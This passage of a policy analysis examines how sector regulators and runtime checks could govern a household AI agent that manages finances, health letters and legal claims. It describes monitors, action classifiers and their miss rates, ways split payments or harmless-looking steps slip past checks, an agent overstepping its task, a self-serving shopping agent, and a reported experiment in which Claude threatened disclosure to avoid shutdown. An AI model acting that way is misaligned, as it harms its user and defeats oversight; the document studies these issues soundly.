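The principle of purpose limitation in data protection law comes close to governing a change of field. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not use it in a way that is incompatible with them. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the organisation considers how the two purposes are connected, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. To use health data, an organisation needs an additional legal ground, such as the person's explicit consent.

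Suppose one of the woman's letters mentions that she will need surgery in March and will be off work for three months. The loan form asks whether she expects her income to change. The agent could do one of three things:

1. Ignore the letter and answer no.
2. Answer that her income will fall from March to May.
3. Attach the letter or name the operation.

The first answer protects her privacy but misleads the lender, which must consider foreseeable falls in a borrower's income. It could also leave her with repayments she can't afford. The third answer gives the lender health information it doesn't need for this question. Sharing that information seems incompatible with a request to organise household finances, and a general consent to "help with my finances" would probably not be explicit enough.

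The second answer is the best of these because it gives the lender the financial fact without the diagnosis. But the agent has still used health data to produce it, and the woman may not want the lender to know that anything is wrong. The supplier should make the agent ask her before it uses the letter for the loan. Under this privacy rule, she would also learn that the agent had moved into another field by starting a credit application.

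Purpose limitation applies in any sector, whether or not the agent is a medical device or its supplier a credit broker. But a supplier can define the purpose as "helping with whatever the user asks", which makes almost any use of the data compatible. In its Tech Futures report on agents, the ICO warned that organisations might set purposes too broadly so as to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls the result "purpose creep" and advises having a clear purpose for the information an agent uses. To follow this advice, a company whose product has no fixed task would have to set a purpose for each task or ask the user whenever the purpose changed.

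The agent may also learn about the woman's health without opening a letter, for example from regular payments to a pharmacy and a hospital car park. The ICO notes in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising, that AI systems may infer things that a person has not disclosed and would not reasonably expect a system to work out. A supplier could not prevent such inferences by blocking access to the medical folder.

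It is also unclear who must comply. The law exempts the woman's own use because it is personal, but not a company that supplies the agent. The supplier could argue that she sets the purpose and that it only processes data on her behalf, although this poorly describes an agent that read the letters without being told to. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO has asked companies for evidence on who counts as the "controller", the party with the main legal responsibility for personal data. It will use the answers in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

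### Gaps

Gaps in oversight can arise even when every regulator does its job. Suppose the woman accepts the lower dose. The agent includes the saving in her budget, which makes the loan look affordable, and then files an insurance claim stating that she is too ill to work. The insurer obtains her pharmacy records and argues that she must be recovering because she takes less medicine. She loses the claim and can't repay the loan.

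The lender saw a plausible budget, the pharmacy saw a smaller order, and the court saw a properly signed claim, so none of them had a reason to raise an alarm. The ICO could in principle examine the whole task, because it has authority over the data in every step. But it would check whether the supplier handled her information lawfully, not whether half a dose was safe.

The DRCF warns of a related problem in which harm arises across a network of agents even if each agent appears benign, which makes the harm difficult to detect and attribute. It is mainly concerned there with agents that learn to keep prices high together, whereas the problem in the household case can arise with only one agent and one customer.

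Better communication between regulators would help with this kind of gap, because the relevant facts exist but nobody has put them together. It would not help where the law is missing. For example, if the agent is not a medical device, no UK health regulator is clearly responsible for its suggestion about the dose.

Consumer law covers some of this gap. The DRCF notes that this law prohibits misleading claims and unfair terms and sets minimum standards of quality and fitness for purpose. A subscriber could argue that an agent that recommends a dangerous dose does not meet those standards. The CMA can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer protection law and fine it. But a court or regulator would usually apply these rules after someone had been hurt, and the rules were not written to test medical advice.

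### Ways to coordinate

One option is to appoint a lead regulator. UK competition regulators already do something similar. The CMA shares some of its competition powers with the FCA and Ofcom, and they agree which of them will take a case. A lead regulator would give an agent's supplier a single contact and reduce the risk that two regulators each wait for the other. The FCA might lead on an agent that mainly makes payments. A household agent has no obvious lead, since the ICO is involved in every step but can't assess an investment or a dose. The lead would have to deal with the supplier and send specialist questions to bodies such as the MHRA. In the EU, the AI Office has a comparable central role for some agents.

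Joint sandboxes would let companies test products with several regulators at once. The FCA, the ICO and the MHRA each run their own sandboxes, and the DRCF's innovation hub has brought companies and its four members together to discuss agents rather than test them. In a joint sandbox, a supplier could run the household folder through its agent while each regulator examined the steps in its field. The main weakness is that participation is voluntary, so companies that ignored the regulators before launch, as the November letter suggests some did, would be the least likely to apply.

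With shared incident reports, a company or user would report a problem once and every relevant regulator would receive it. At present, a company must usually tell the ICO about a serious data breach within 72 hours, and patients can report side effects to the MHRA. An agent's suggestion to lower a dose fits neither system well if it involves no breach and has not yet hurt anyone. A shared system would need a common definition of an incident and clear legal permission to share information, because statutes restrict what the FCA and the CMA may disclose. It would also have to limit the personal data in each report, or it would create the same conflict over records.

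Sharing reports would probably do the most to address combined harms, because a lead regulator can act only on what it knows and a sandbox covers only an early version of a product. But users can't report harms they haven't noticed, so regulators could look for such harms themselves. The CMA already uses AI agents to find "drip pricing", in which a business adds fees as a customer goes through a purchase. Regulators could use the same method to test personal agents on long household tasks, and send the results to the MHRA and the legal regulators as well as the forum's members.

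### Is existing law enough?

The regulators are right that existing UK regimes cover agents. Every step of the household task falls under at least data protection law. But existing law may not deal adequately with every harm, and the regulators have been careful not to promise that it does.

In the March paper, the regulators report concerns that more advanced agents could make it harder to establish who is accountable under existing laws. Respondents to their request for evidence thought the regulators might need to do more to keep the rules up to date. Ofcom is considering whether its telecoms framework needs to change. In the summer, the DRCF sought views on managing AI risks to consumers in its *Call for Input* (2026). According to the law firm Wiggin, the forum asked which regulatory tools and market interventions were needed, and made clear that consumers probably could not manage the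 risks alone. Mills has similarly called for a stronger FCA, as PYMNTS reported in July.

A regulator can enforce existing law and look for gaps in it without contradicting itself. According to the DRCF, Mills and other panellists at its 2026 Responsible AI Forum recommended doing both. The regulators' position also has some support from the ICO, which studied how advertisers use agents and concluded that agents create no new set of data protection requirements, though they can change how organisations need to apply the existing ones.

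That finding concerns one area of law in one industry and can't be extended to medical advice. The March paper is also limited, because it considered only risks that the DRCF's four member regulators have the powers to address. None of the four is responsible for medicine, so they were unlikely to find the gap in the dose step. The claim that existing law is enough is therefore weakest where the agent suggests a lower dose.

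### Federal and state bodies in the United States

The US divides authority between levels of government as well as between sectors. In the household task, the SEC and the FDA might each be responsible for one step, and state authorities for much of the rest. A supplier that sold its agent nationwide could face a different set of regulators in each customer's state.

Federal law also has no general equivalent of purpose limitation. The main federal health privacy law applies to health care providers, insurers and companies that work for them, so it would not usually protect letters that a patient gave to her own agent. Some states, including California, have broader privacy laws.

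But some US authorities can act across sectors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and in April 2023 it joined three other federal agencies in declaring that existing laws apply to automated systems, much as the UK regulators did three years later. State attorneys general enforce similar state consumer laws. An attorney general could bring a single case about the loan, the dose and the lawsuit if the supplier had misled customers about what its agent could safely do, although a judgment under one state's law would not settle the matter in other states.

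## Can sector rules be applied while an agent is working?

Regulators usually learn what an agent did only afterward. A runtime check tests an agent's actions while it works, so it could in principle apply credit rules to a loan application and medical rules to a suggested dose within the same task. Runtime checks work fairly well for clear rules about actions, such as "ask before applying for a loan". They work less well for advice and for regulated acts made up of steps that are each harmless on their own.

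### Limiting the tools

The simplest check is a list of the tools an agent may open. If the supplier blocks lenders' websites, the agent can't apply for a loan there. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) contrasts such limits with written instructions to the model, which make a forbidden action less likely but cannot prevent it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that giving an agent the policy reduces violations but leaves substantial errors.

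A tool list does not restrict how the agent uses a permitted tool. The woman's agent needs her mailbox to find bills, but it could also use the mailbox to send a court claim. A browser gives access to nearly every field, so the supplier would have to limit particular websites or functions, for example by letting the agent read bank statements but not make transfers. The agent could still suggest a lower dose, because it can give advice without using a tool.

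### Labelling tools and data by field

A supplier could also label each tool and type of data by field, and let the agent use only those that suit the task. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a similar monitor for data protection law. In their shop example, the refund tool's purpose is "support", so it may use only an email address and an order number. The monitor checks each tool call and reply against the whole session. For instance, it blocks a marketing email unless the shop's own system has already recorded the customer's consent.

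Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on agents for retail, air travel, medical records and opening bank accounts, with 400 attack dialogues for each. They used an older model, GPT-4o mini, and set it up not to refuse requests. With accurate labels, the monitor blocked every violation and no harmless requests. When they removed 10% of the data labels at random, up to 12% of violations of a given kind got through. With half the labels missing, up to 60% got through. Adding wrong labels at a rate of 10% caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless conversations.

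The labels are therefore the weak point. In the household task, a "health" label on the medical letters could make the agent ask before reading them for a financial purpose. This would be easier than judging its suggestion about the dose afterwards. But the bank statements also show payments to a pharmacy, and they would probably be labelled only "finance".

Kahani and colleagues chose data protection law partly because one set of rules covered all four fields. Applying sector rules would require a separate set for each field and country. *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (2026) proposes a set for finance in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The agent compares its task with a table of legal provisions and, if none appears to apply, continues under ordinary company policy. That default is risky for a general-purpose agent, because the agent would treat anything missing from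 the table as unregulated.

### Do enforced rules improve results?

Experiments with customer service agents give mixed results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) covers 164 airline and retail tasks, with 1,968 trials per model. When agents broke the policy, enforcement improved compliance without reducing task success, and it changed the average running time by less than 7%. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small checks on an agent's planned database changes can raise its success rate by preventing mistakes it could not recover from. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports no significant effect from the checks it tested.

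A check can help only when the agent would otherwise have broken the rule, so results will vary with the agent and the task. These experiments also used company policies on matters such as bookings and refunds, which are easier to turn into software than the legal definition of investment advice.

### Classifying each planned action

An action classifier is a separate AI model that examines an agent's planned actions and decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for a coding agent. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead automatically. A fast filter, set to block when in doubt, examines the rest, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After three blocks in a row,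 or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

The classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. This rule would suit cases where an agent moves from one field to another, since "put my finances in order" would not authorise a lawsuit. However, like OpenAI's "Allow read actions" setting, the classifier would let a household agent open the medical letters without a check.

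Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its staff's coding agents and found that it wrongly stopped 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

### Errors over 40 steps

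Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 40 steps, 3 of them regulated, and the classifier's errors are independent. If the classifier misses 5% of regulated steps, it catches all three in about 86% of tasks (0.95³) and lets at least one through in the other 14%. If it also wrongly stops 2% of the other 37 steps, it makes no false stops in about 47% of tasks (0.98³⁷) and needlessly interrupts the other 53%.

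The table shows the same calculation with Anthropic's error rates. These rates come from dangerous coding actions rather than regulated steps, and 52 cases are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely.

| Classifier | Regulated steps missed | Other steps wrongly stopped | Tasks with a missed step | Tasks with a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 5% | 2% | 14% | 53% |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 19% | 96% |
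| Anthropic's full classifier | 17% | 0.4% | 43% | 14% |

To keep each kind of error below 5% of tasks, a classifier could miss at most about 1.7% of regulated steps and wrongly stop at most about 0.14% of other steps.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that does not recognise credit broking may miss all three regulated steps in one task and none in the next. Misses would then be concentrated in fewer tasks.

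A false stop also doesn't always have to interrupt the user. The coding company Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, but only about 7% of chats include an interruption. The classifier gives the agent a reason for each block, and the agent can often find a less risky way to continue.

### Regulated acts made of harmless steps

The calculation assumes that each regulated step is recognisable on its own. In the loan example, harmless steps add up to credit broking, so a classifier could judge each step correctly and still let them all through.

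*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and later asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless.

Their monitor keeps its own record of where each file's contents came from. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's original instruction. It can allow the action, report a violation, or report that it lacks the evidence to decide. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers used it to block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

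A monitor can also keep running totals. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), checks on individual payments never caught a large payment that an agent had split into small ones, but a limit on the total always did.

For the loan, a monitor could record whether the agent had picked the lender, whether it had used the woman's financial details, and whether it was about to send them. It could ask for her approval once all three were true. But preparatory work can count as credit broking before the agent sends anything, so the request might come too late. A rule that applied sooner would also stop people who only wanted to compare rates. Broad rules like this can raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that the generic rules tested in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

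The combined effect of many pieces of advice is even harder to check. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a financial or health adviser that an attacker has taken over. It could steer the user over many conversations by choosing what to emphasise, while each answer seemed helpful. A record of files and payments would not show this steering.

### Asking the user

Many systems ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

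Anthropic published the study to justify replacing approval requests with its classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone about to borrow money in her own name would probably read more carefully. Still, real incidents suggest that people stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

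Better information helps people refuse an agent's unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four designs. Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with a full log of the agent's steps shown alongside the user's original instructions, and 24.2% with a summary of the combined consequences. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. The summary roughly doubled the typical decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds, so it would be tiresome at every step.

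A supplier could reserve such summaries for when the agent moves from one field to another. Before opening the letters, the agent might ask whether it may read the user's medical letters to look for savings. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when asked about the direction of the work.

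Approval can also go out of date. In an example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), an insurer's agent is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 without asking a senior employee. It approves one for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the insurer pays. The system should then cancel the approval and ask a senior employee. A household agent should likewise ask the woman again if a lender changes the interest rate after she has approved the application.

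### Licensed professionals and authorised services

The woman can decide whether she wants a loan, but her approval does not make a lower dose safe, so the agent needs a professional for some steps. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026) describes a financial compliance agent that can either answer a question or pass it to a qualified person. Its rules include 16 principles based on the FCA's, such as staying within one's competence and referring people to specialists.

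Professional approval is the only one of these checks that can satisfy a status trigger, because a solicitor or doctor can take responsibility for the work. But the agent must recognise when it needs approval, and the professional must see enough of the file to judge the request. A pharmacist who received hundreds of requests a day from household agents might start approving them out of habit.

Alternatively, the agent could hand the step to an authorised service, as OpenAI plans to do with tax experts. The service then applies the rules of its field, so the agent's supplier needs no expertise in them. This works well if the agent stops at the right point and passes on only the information the service needs. The supplier may still have duties of its own, since introducing a customer to a lender may itself be credit broking.

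### Traffic lights and acts that nobody may delegate

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes a "traffic light" system for authorising an agent's tasks and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Both proposals belong to contract law. The traffic light would show other parties what an agent has authority to do, using a colour for people and a digital certificate for machines. The paper applies this to an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, for which a tribunal held the airline liable. Under the proposal, the chatbot could have signalled that it had authority to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant special terms.

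A lender could use such a signal to refuse an application from an agent with no authority to borrow, so the check would not depend on the agent's supplier alone. But the proposal could leave the woman worse off, because her private limits on the agent would not bind the lender unless the lender knew or should have known about them. If she had told the agent never to borrow but its certificate did not show this, she might have to honour the loan.

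Hacker and Holweg's list would cover sales of core assets, structural changes to companies, and commitments above a set value, for example €1 million, so it would rarely affect a household. *The Interposition Problem*, a comment on the European Commission's Futurium forum, has a list more relevant to households, which includes medical decisions with irreversible physical effects, legal filings, and irrevocable payments above a limit the user sets.

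A fixed list of tasks that people may not delegate to agents is easy to understand and fairly easy to enforce. But a strict ban on delegating legal filings could harm someone too ill to manage the paperwork. The courts' existing signature rules avoid this problem because they let an agent prepare the claim but require the person to adopt it by signing.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Some agent systems are designed to ask a person based on how much damage an action could do and whether it could be reversed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. Irreversible actions may be rare enough for this to be practical. Cosmic reports Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, which would mean about one irreversible action for every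 three 40-step tasks. However, almost half of the actions in that research were in software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version.

Whether an action can be reversed is a poor guide to which sector's rules apply. The woman can reverse a transfer between her own accounts, but it may still count as a regulated payment service. Withdrawing the agent's suggestion of a lower dose won't help if she has already acted on it.

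### Article 14 and human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one would not cover most of the household task.

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that the requirement for a stop button assumes that someone can halt an agent in a safe state. An agent that has moved money but not yet paid a bill may have no such state. A person may also be too slow to intervene. They call for more attention to technical measures such as automatic logging and the detection of unusual behaviour.

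Approval requests alone may not satisfy Article 14 either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) concludes that a person who rubber-stamps a system's output is present in the decision but provides no meaningful oversight. An employer whose staff approved nearly every request from a hiring agent would struggle to show that they were overseeing it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people set an agent's limits in advance, supervise it as it works and inspect the results, instead of only reacting to each action. Hacker and Holweg would add minimum intervals between reviews and require organisations to document what each review found. These ideas fit Article 14 reasonably well, because it requires effective oversight but not human approval of every step.

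For agents outside the high-risk category, data protection law offers a simpler test. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the Spanish data protection authority advises human oversight for any agent that processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action that affects people. The woman's agent does all three when it reads incoming email, opens her medical letters and applies for a loan. The test works in any sector but does not specify what the overseer should check.

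### Logs that a regulator can replay

A log lets a regulator examine the whole task afterwards, including combinations of steps that nobody noticed at the time. To be useful, it must record more than the final result. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes that the log show whether the agent had authority for each step and whether each lasting change matched an action the rules allowed.

Kaptein and colleagues want runtime rules to be deterministic, so that the same facts always produce the same decision. An auditor with the log could then rerun the rules and confirm that the supplier had applied them. An auditor who reran a classifier based on a language model could not rely on getting the same answer. Kahani and colleagues wrote a second version of their rules that an outsider can run on a stored log using standard software. Its results matched those of the original monitor in all 720 test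 sessions.

Replay cannot prevent harm, and it can confirm that the supplier applied its rules but not that the rules were correct. But it could also let a regulator apply a new rule to old logs. The FCA, for example, could count how often an agent had recommended a named fund before anyone complained.

### Who would certify the checks

No regulator in the EU, UK or US appears to certify runtime checks for sector rules. Suppliers' own test results would be a poor substitute, because results depend heavily on the test cases. Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands in the study with paid testers and 83% of the 52 real cases. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions. A certifier would therefore have to choose the test cases itself and keep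 some secret.

It would also have to check whether the software states the law correctly. *Soteria* (2026) reports that turning each of several written policies into formal rules took only a few hours, but that some rules later turned out to be wrong or missing. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which describes a similar system, recommends that the policy's owners review the rules and warns against using the system as the only control on high-stakes actions.

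Regulators are the natural reviewers for sector rules. In the UK, the FCA could review the rules on credit and the MHRA those on medical devices, while an independent auditor tested whether the software applied them. But the FCA could not certify a simple answer to whether a subscription counts as a fee for credit broking while the law remains unclear.

The AI Act offers only a partial template. Providers can assess most of the listed high-risk systems themselves, and the European technical standards that would help them were still unfinished in the spring of 2026. Gardhouse and Oueslati want those standards to explain how human oversight should work for agents. Hacker and Holweg want regulators, companies and academics to develop tests and certification together. Any certificate would have to specify the model, tools and version of the rules, because changing any of them could make the test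 results out of date.

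## Should the rules attach to the agent or its developer instead of the use?

Sector rules are weakest when the household agent suggests a lower dose, because the supplier never offered it as a medical product and no licensed person took part. Several proposals would attach duties to the AI model, the company behind it or the agent's conduct. If the woman followed the suggestion and ended up in hospital, nobody would then first have to establish which sector the agent had entered. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) observe in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers increasingly want to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its applications.

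Most of these proposals would not reliably have prevented the wrong dose. The new US state laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, barely address such errors. But some of the proposals would give medical regulators and injured users evidence they now lack.

### Duties on the model

The EU already regulates general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The AI Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, and be able to spread at scale to products built on the model. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply.

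Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Code requires a provider to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for other risks that meet the Act's definition, test how the model behaves with tools and over a sequence of actions, and withhold the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

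The main advantage of applying the rules to the model's provider is that one fix reaches every product built on the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, a problem its provider can prevent more reliably than dozens of downstream developers with overlapping safeguards. If a provider trained its model to refer people to a pharmacist before they changed a prescription, even a start-up's household agent built on that model would probably do the same.

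The Code does not clearly require such training, because a wrong dose is not one of the four named risks. A lawyer could argue that it is still a systemic risk if millions of people used agents that tended to skimp on medicine. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a much weaker chatbot can also recommend the wrong dose.

A model provider also cannot foresee every risk that arises once another company gives the model tools and a task. *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi, 2026), the CERNAI brief that criticised traditional risk assessment, adds that the Code relies heavily on filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Faroldi considers this inadequate for agents because the harm comes from a whole course of behaviour. The dose is a partial exception because a filter could catch the one sentence that recommends it, but a crude filter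 would also stop the agent from reading out the dose on the label.

### Duties on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI. Its sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper does not choose among the possible requirements, which include reporting dangerous new capabilities at regular intervals, appointing a chief risk officer and, at the strict end, accepting inspections like those at nuclear plants.

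Supporters of rules triggered by characteristics of the developer prefer them because companies change more slowly than models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. That training threshold would almost certainly have excluded OpenAI's o1-mini, which did better at coding and mathematics than many larger models because it used more computing power while working out an answer. Rules for models also don't address failures elsewhere in a company, such as poor protection of its technical secrets.

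Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug manufacturers. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. A personal agent is more like the bank's product, since its supplier can change the model or its tools at any time. This is a good reason to supervise the supplier continuously, even when the agent gives medical advice.

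One objection is that a company could stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the manoeuvre would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that the rules would miss dangerous systems from smaller companies. The objection matters even more for household agents than for the extreme risks they discuss. A five-person start-up could sell an agent built on someone else's model, and a wrong dose from that agent would be just as harmful as one from OpenAI's. Their proposal covers only risks from frontier development, and they do not offer it as the only form of AI regulation, so the wrong dose is largely outside the problem they set out to solve.

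### Do the new state laws cover a wrong dose?

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. These frameworks are the companies' published accounts of how they assess and manage severe risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the three laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

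| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

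New York's duties to publish and report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would exempt many suppliers of household agents.

These laws are far from covering the household case. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A wrong dose for one patient meets neither condition. The same wrong dose for a thousand patients might count as a thousand separate incidents, and giving bad advice is not one of the listed actions.

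SB 53 might apply in one narrow case, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. If the woman had forbidden the agent to open her medical letters and it had opened them anyway, a lawyer could try to argue that this was loss of control. The argument would be weak if the agent had only given bad advice while doing what she asked. In any case, any report would go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is not a medical regulator.

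Critics find these laws too weak even for the risks they address. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A company could therefore publish and follow a framework that never mentions medical advice. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

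The state laws may not last either. A December 2025 executive order sought to override state AI regulation, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). Lawfare reports that the federal government is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, an industry body that would write binding rules under an agency's supervision. Critics fear that companies would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. The Cato Institute cites FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, as evidence that such rules can keep pace with an industry. But FINRA's staff specialise in the products that its members sell. Staff at an equivalent body for AI developers would specialise in models, so they would still need outside expertise on questions such as which doses are dangerous.

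### An agent that obeys the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them the rights of a legal person. It also calls for developers to design agents that refuse to break the law even when the user orders it. The paper contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its user.

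They argue this is now realistic because AI models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so nobody needs to translate each law into code. An organisation would have to show that an agent had passed a test of law-following before using it in some high-stakes settings.

They also imagine an AI system that runs a prison and wrongly withholds a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging his sight. He could have sued a human warden under federal civil rights law, but that law allows claims only against a "person". He may have no claim against the state either, because it has immunity. It is similarly unclear whether US medical licensing rules cover an agent's advice.

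This approach is attractive for general-purpose agents because an agent would take its legal duties with it from one field to another. How well this would work in the dose example depends on which laws the agent had to follow. In New York, an agent that followed the rules for humans might recognise that recommending a dose was unlicensed medical practice. In England, which has no general ban on giving medical advice, a law-abiding agent could make the same recommendation. O'Keefe and colleagues also give central criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law priority over more specialised rules, which might include medical licensing.

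Basic tort law could do more, since it requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. An agent designed to meet that standard would have a reason to send the woman to her pharmacist. But if it wrongly assessed the lower dose as safe, it might not detect any legal problem.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make legal compliance last. A 2025 Anthropic experiment gives some support for this doubt. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Claude learned from simulated company emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Newer models may behave better, but O'Keefe and colleagues themselves acknowledge that methods for making AI follow human constraints often fail. They are also unsure when private companies should have to prove that their agents follow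 the law, and think the case for requiring proof is strongest for government.

### An agent that is loyal to its user

Other proposals borrow from agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that a human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority given, and pass on important facts. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty.

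Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, would impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents, especially in finance and healthcare. They argue that disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough, because the user may never see the options the agent rejected. The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft by Senator Mark Warner, would require suppliers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would prohibit some self-serving conduct by agents.

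A duty of loyalty would help if the supplier earned a commission on a cheaper medicine. But it would not make an incompetent adviser safe, and the household agent was being fairly loyal when it suggested a lower dose to save its user money. Kolt notes that human agents often cause harm because of their motives, whereas AI agents often lack competence.

The limits on an agent's authority fit the case better. Agency law requires an agent to interpret instructions reasonably, and sometimes to ask what the principal meant. A request for help with household finances does not obviously include permission to give medical advice. Kolt suggests training "humble" agents that are uncertain about their user's goals and so more likely to ask. Such an agent might have asked the woman before it considered her medicine, and she could have said no. The agent also had a duty to pass on important facts, so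 it should have told her that no clinician had checked its suggestion.

These duties are hard to transfer to software. Kolt points out that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows", so a court would struggle to decide what the agent should have disclosed. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that current agency law cannot deal adequately with "shadow principals", whose presence behind an AI agent undermines the law's goals. Lee would adapt agency law to address this. Placing the duty on the supplier, as Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, avoids some of these problems because a court can order a company to pay. But their proposed duty covers only the task the user delegated, so the supplier could argue that the woman never delegated any decision about her medicine.

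### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability rules let companies choose their safeguards but make them pay if someone is hurt. O'Keefe and colleagues report that some scholars would hold companies responsible for their agents much as employers are responsible for their employees. Faroldi recommends that the European Commission study compulsory insurance, backstop liability for developers, and compensation schemes for particular sectors.

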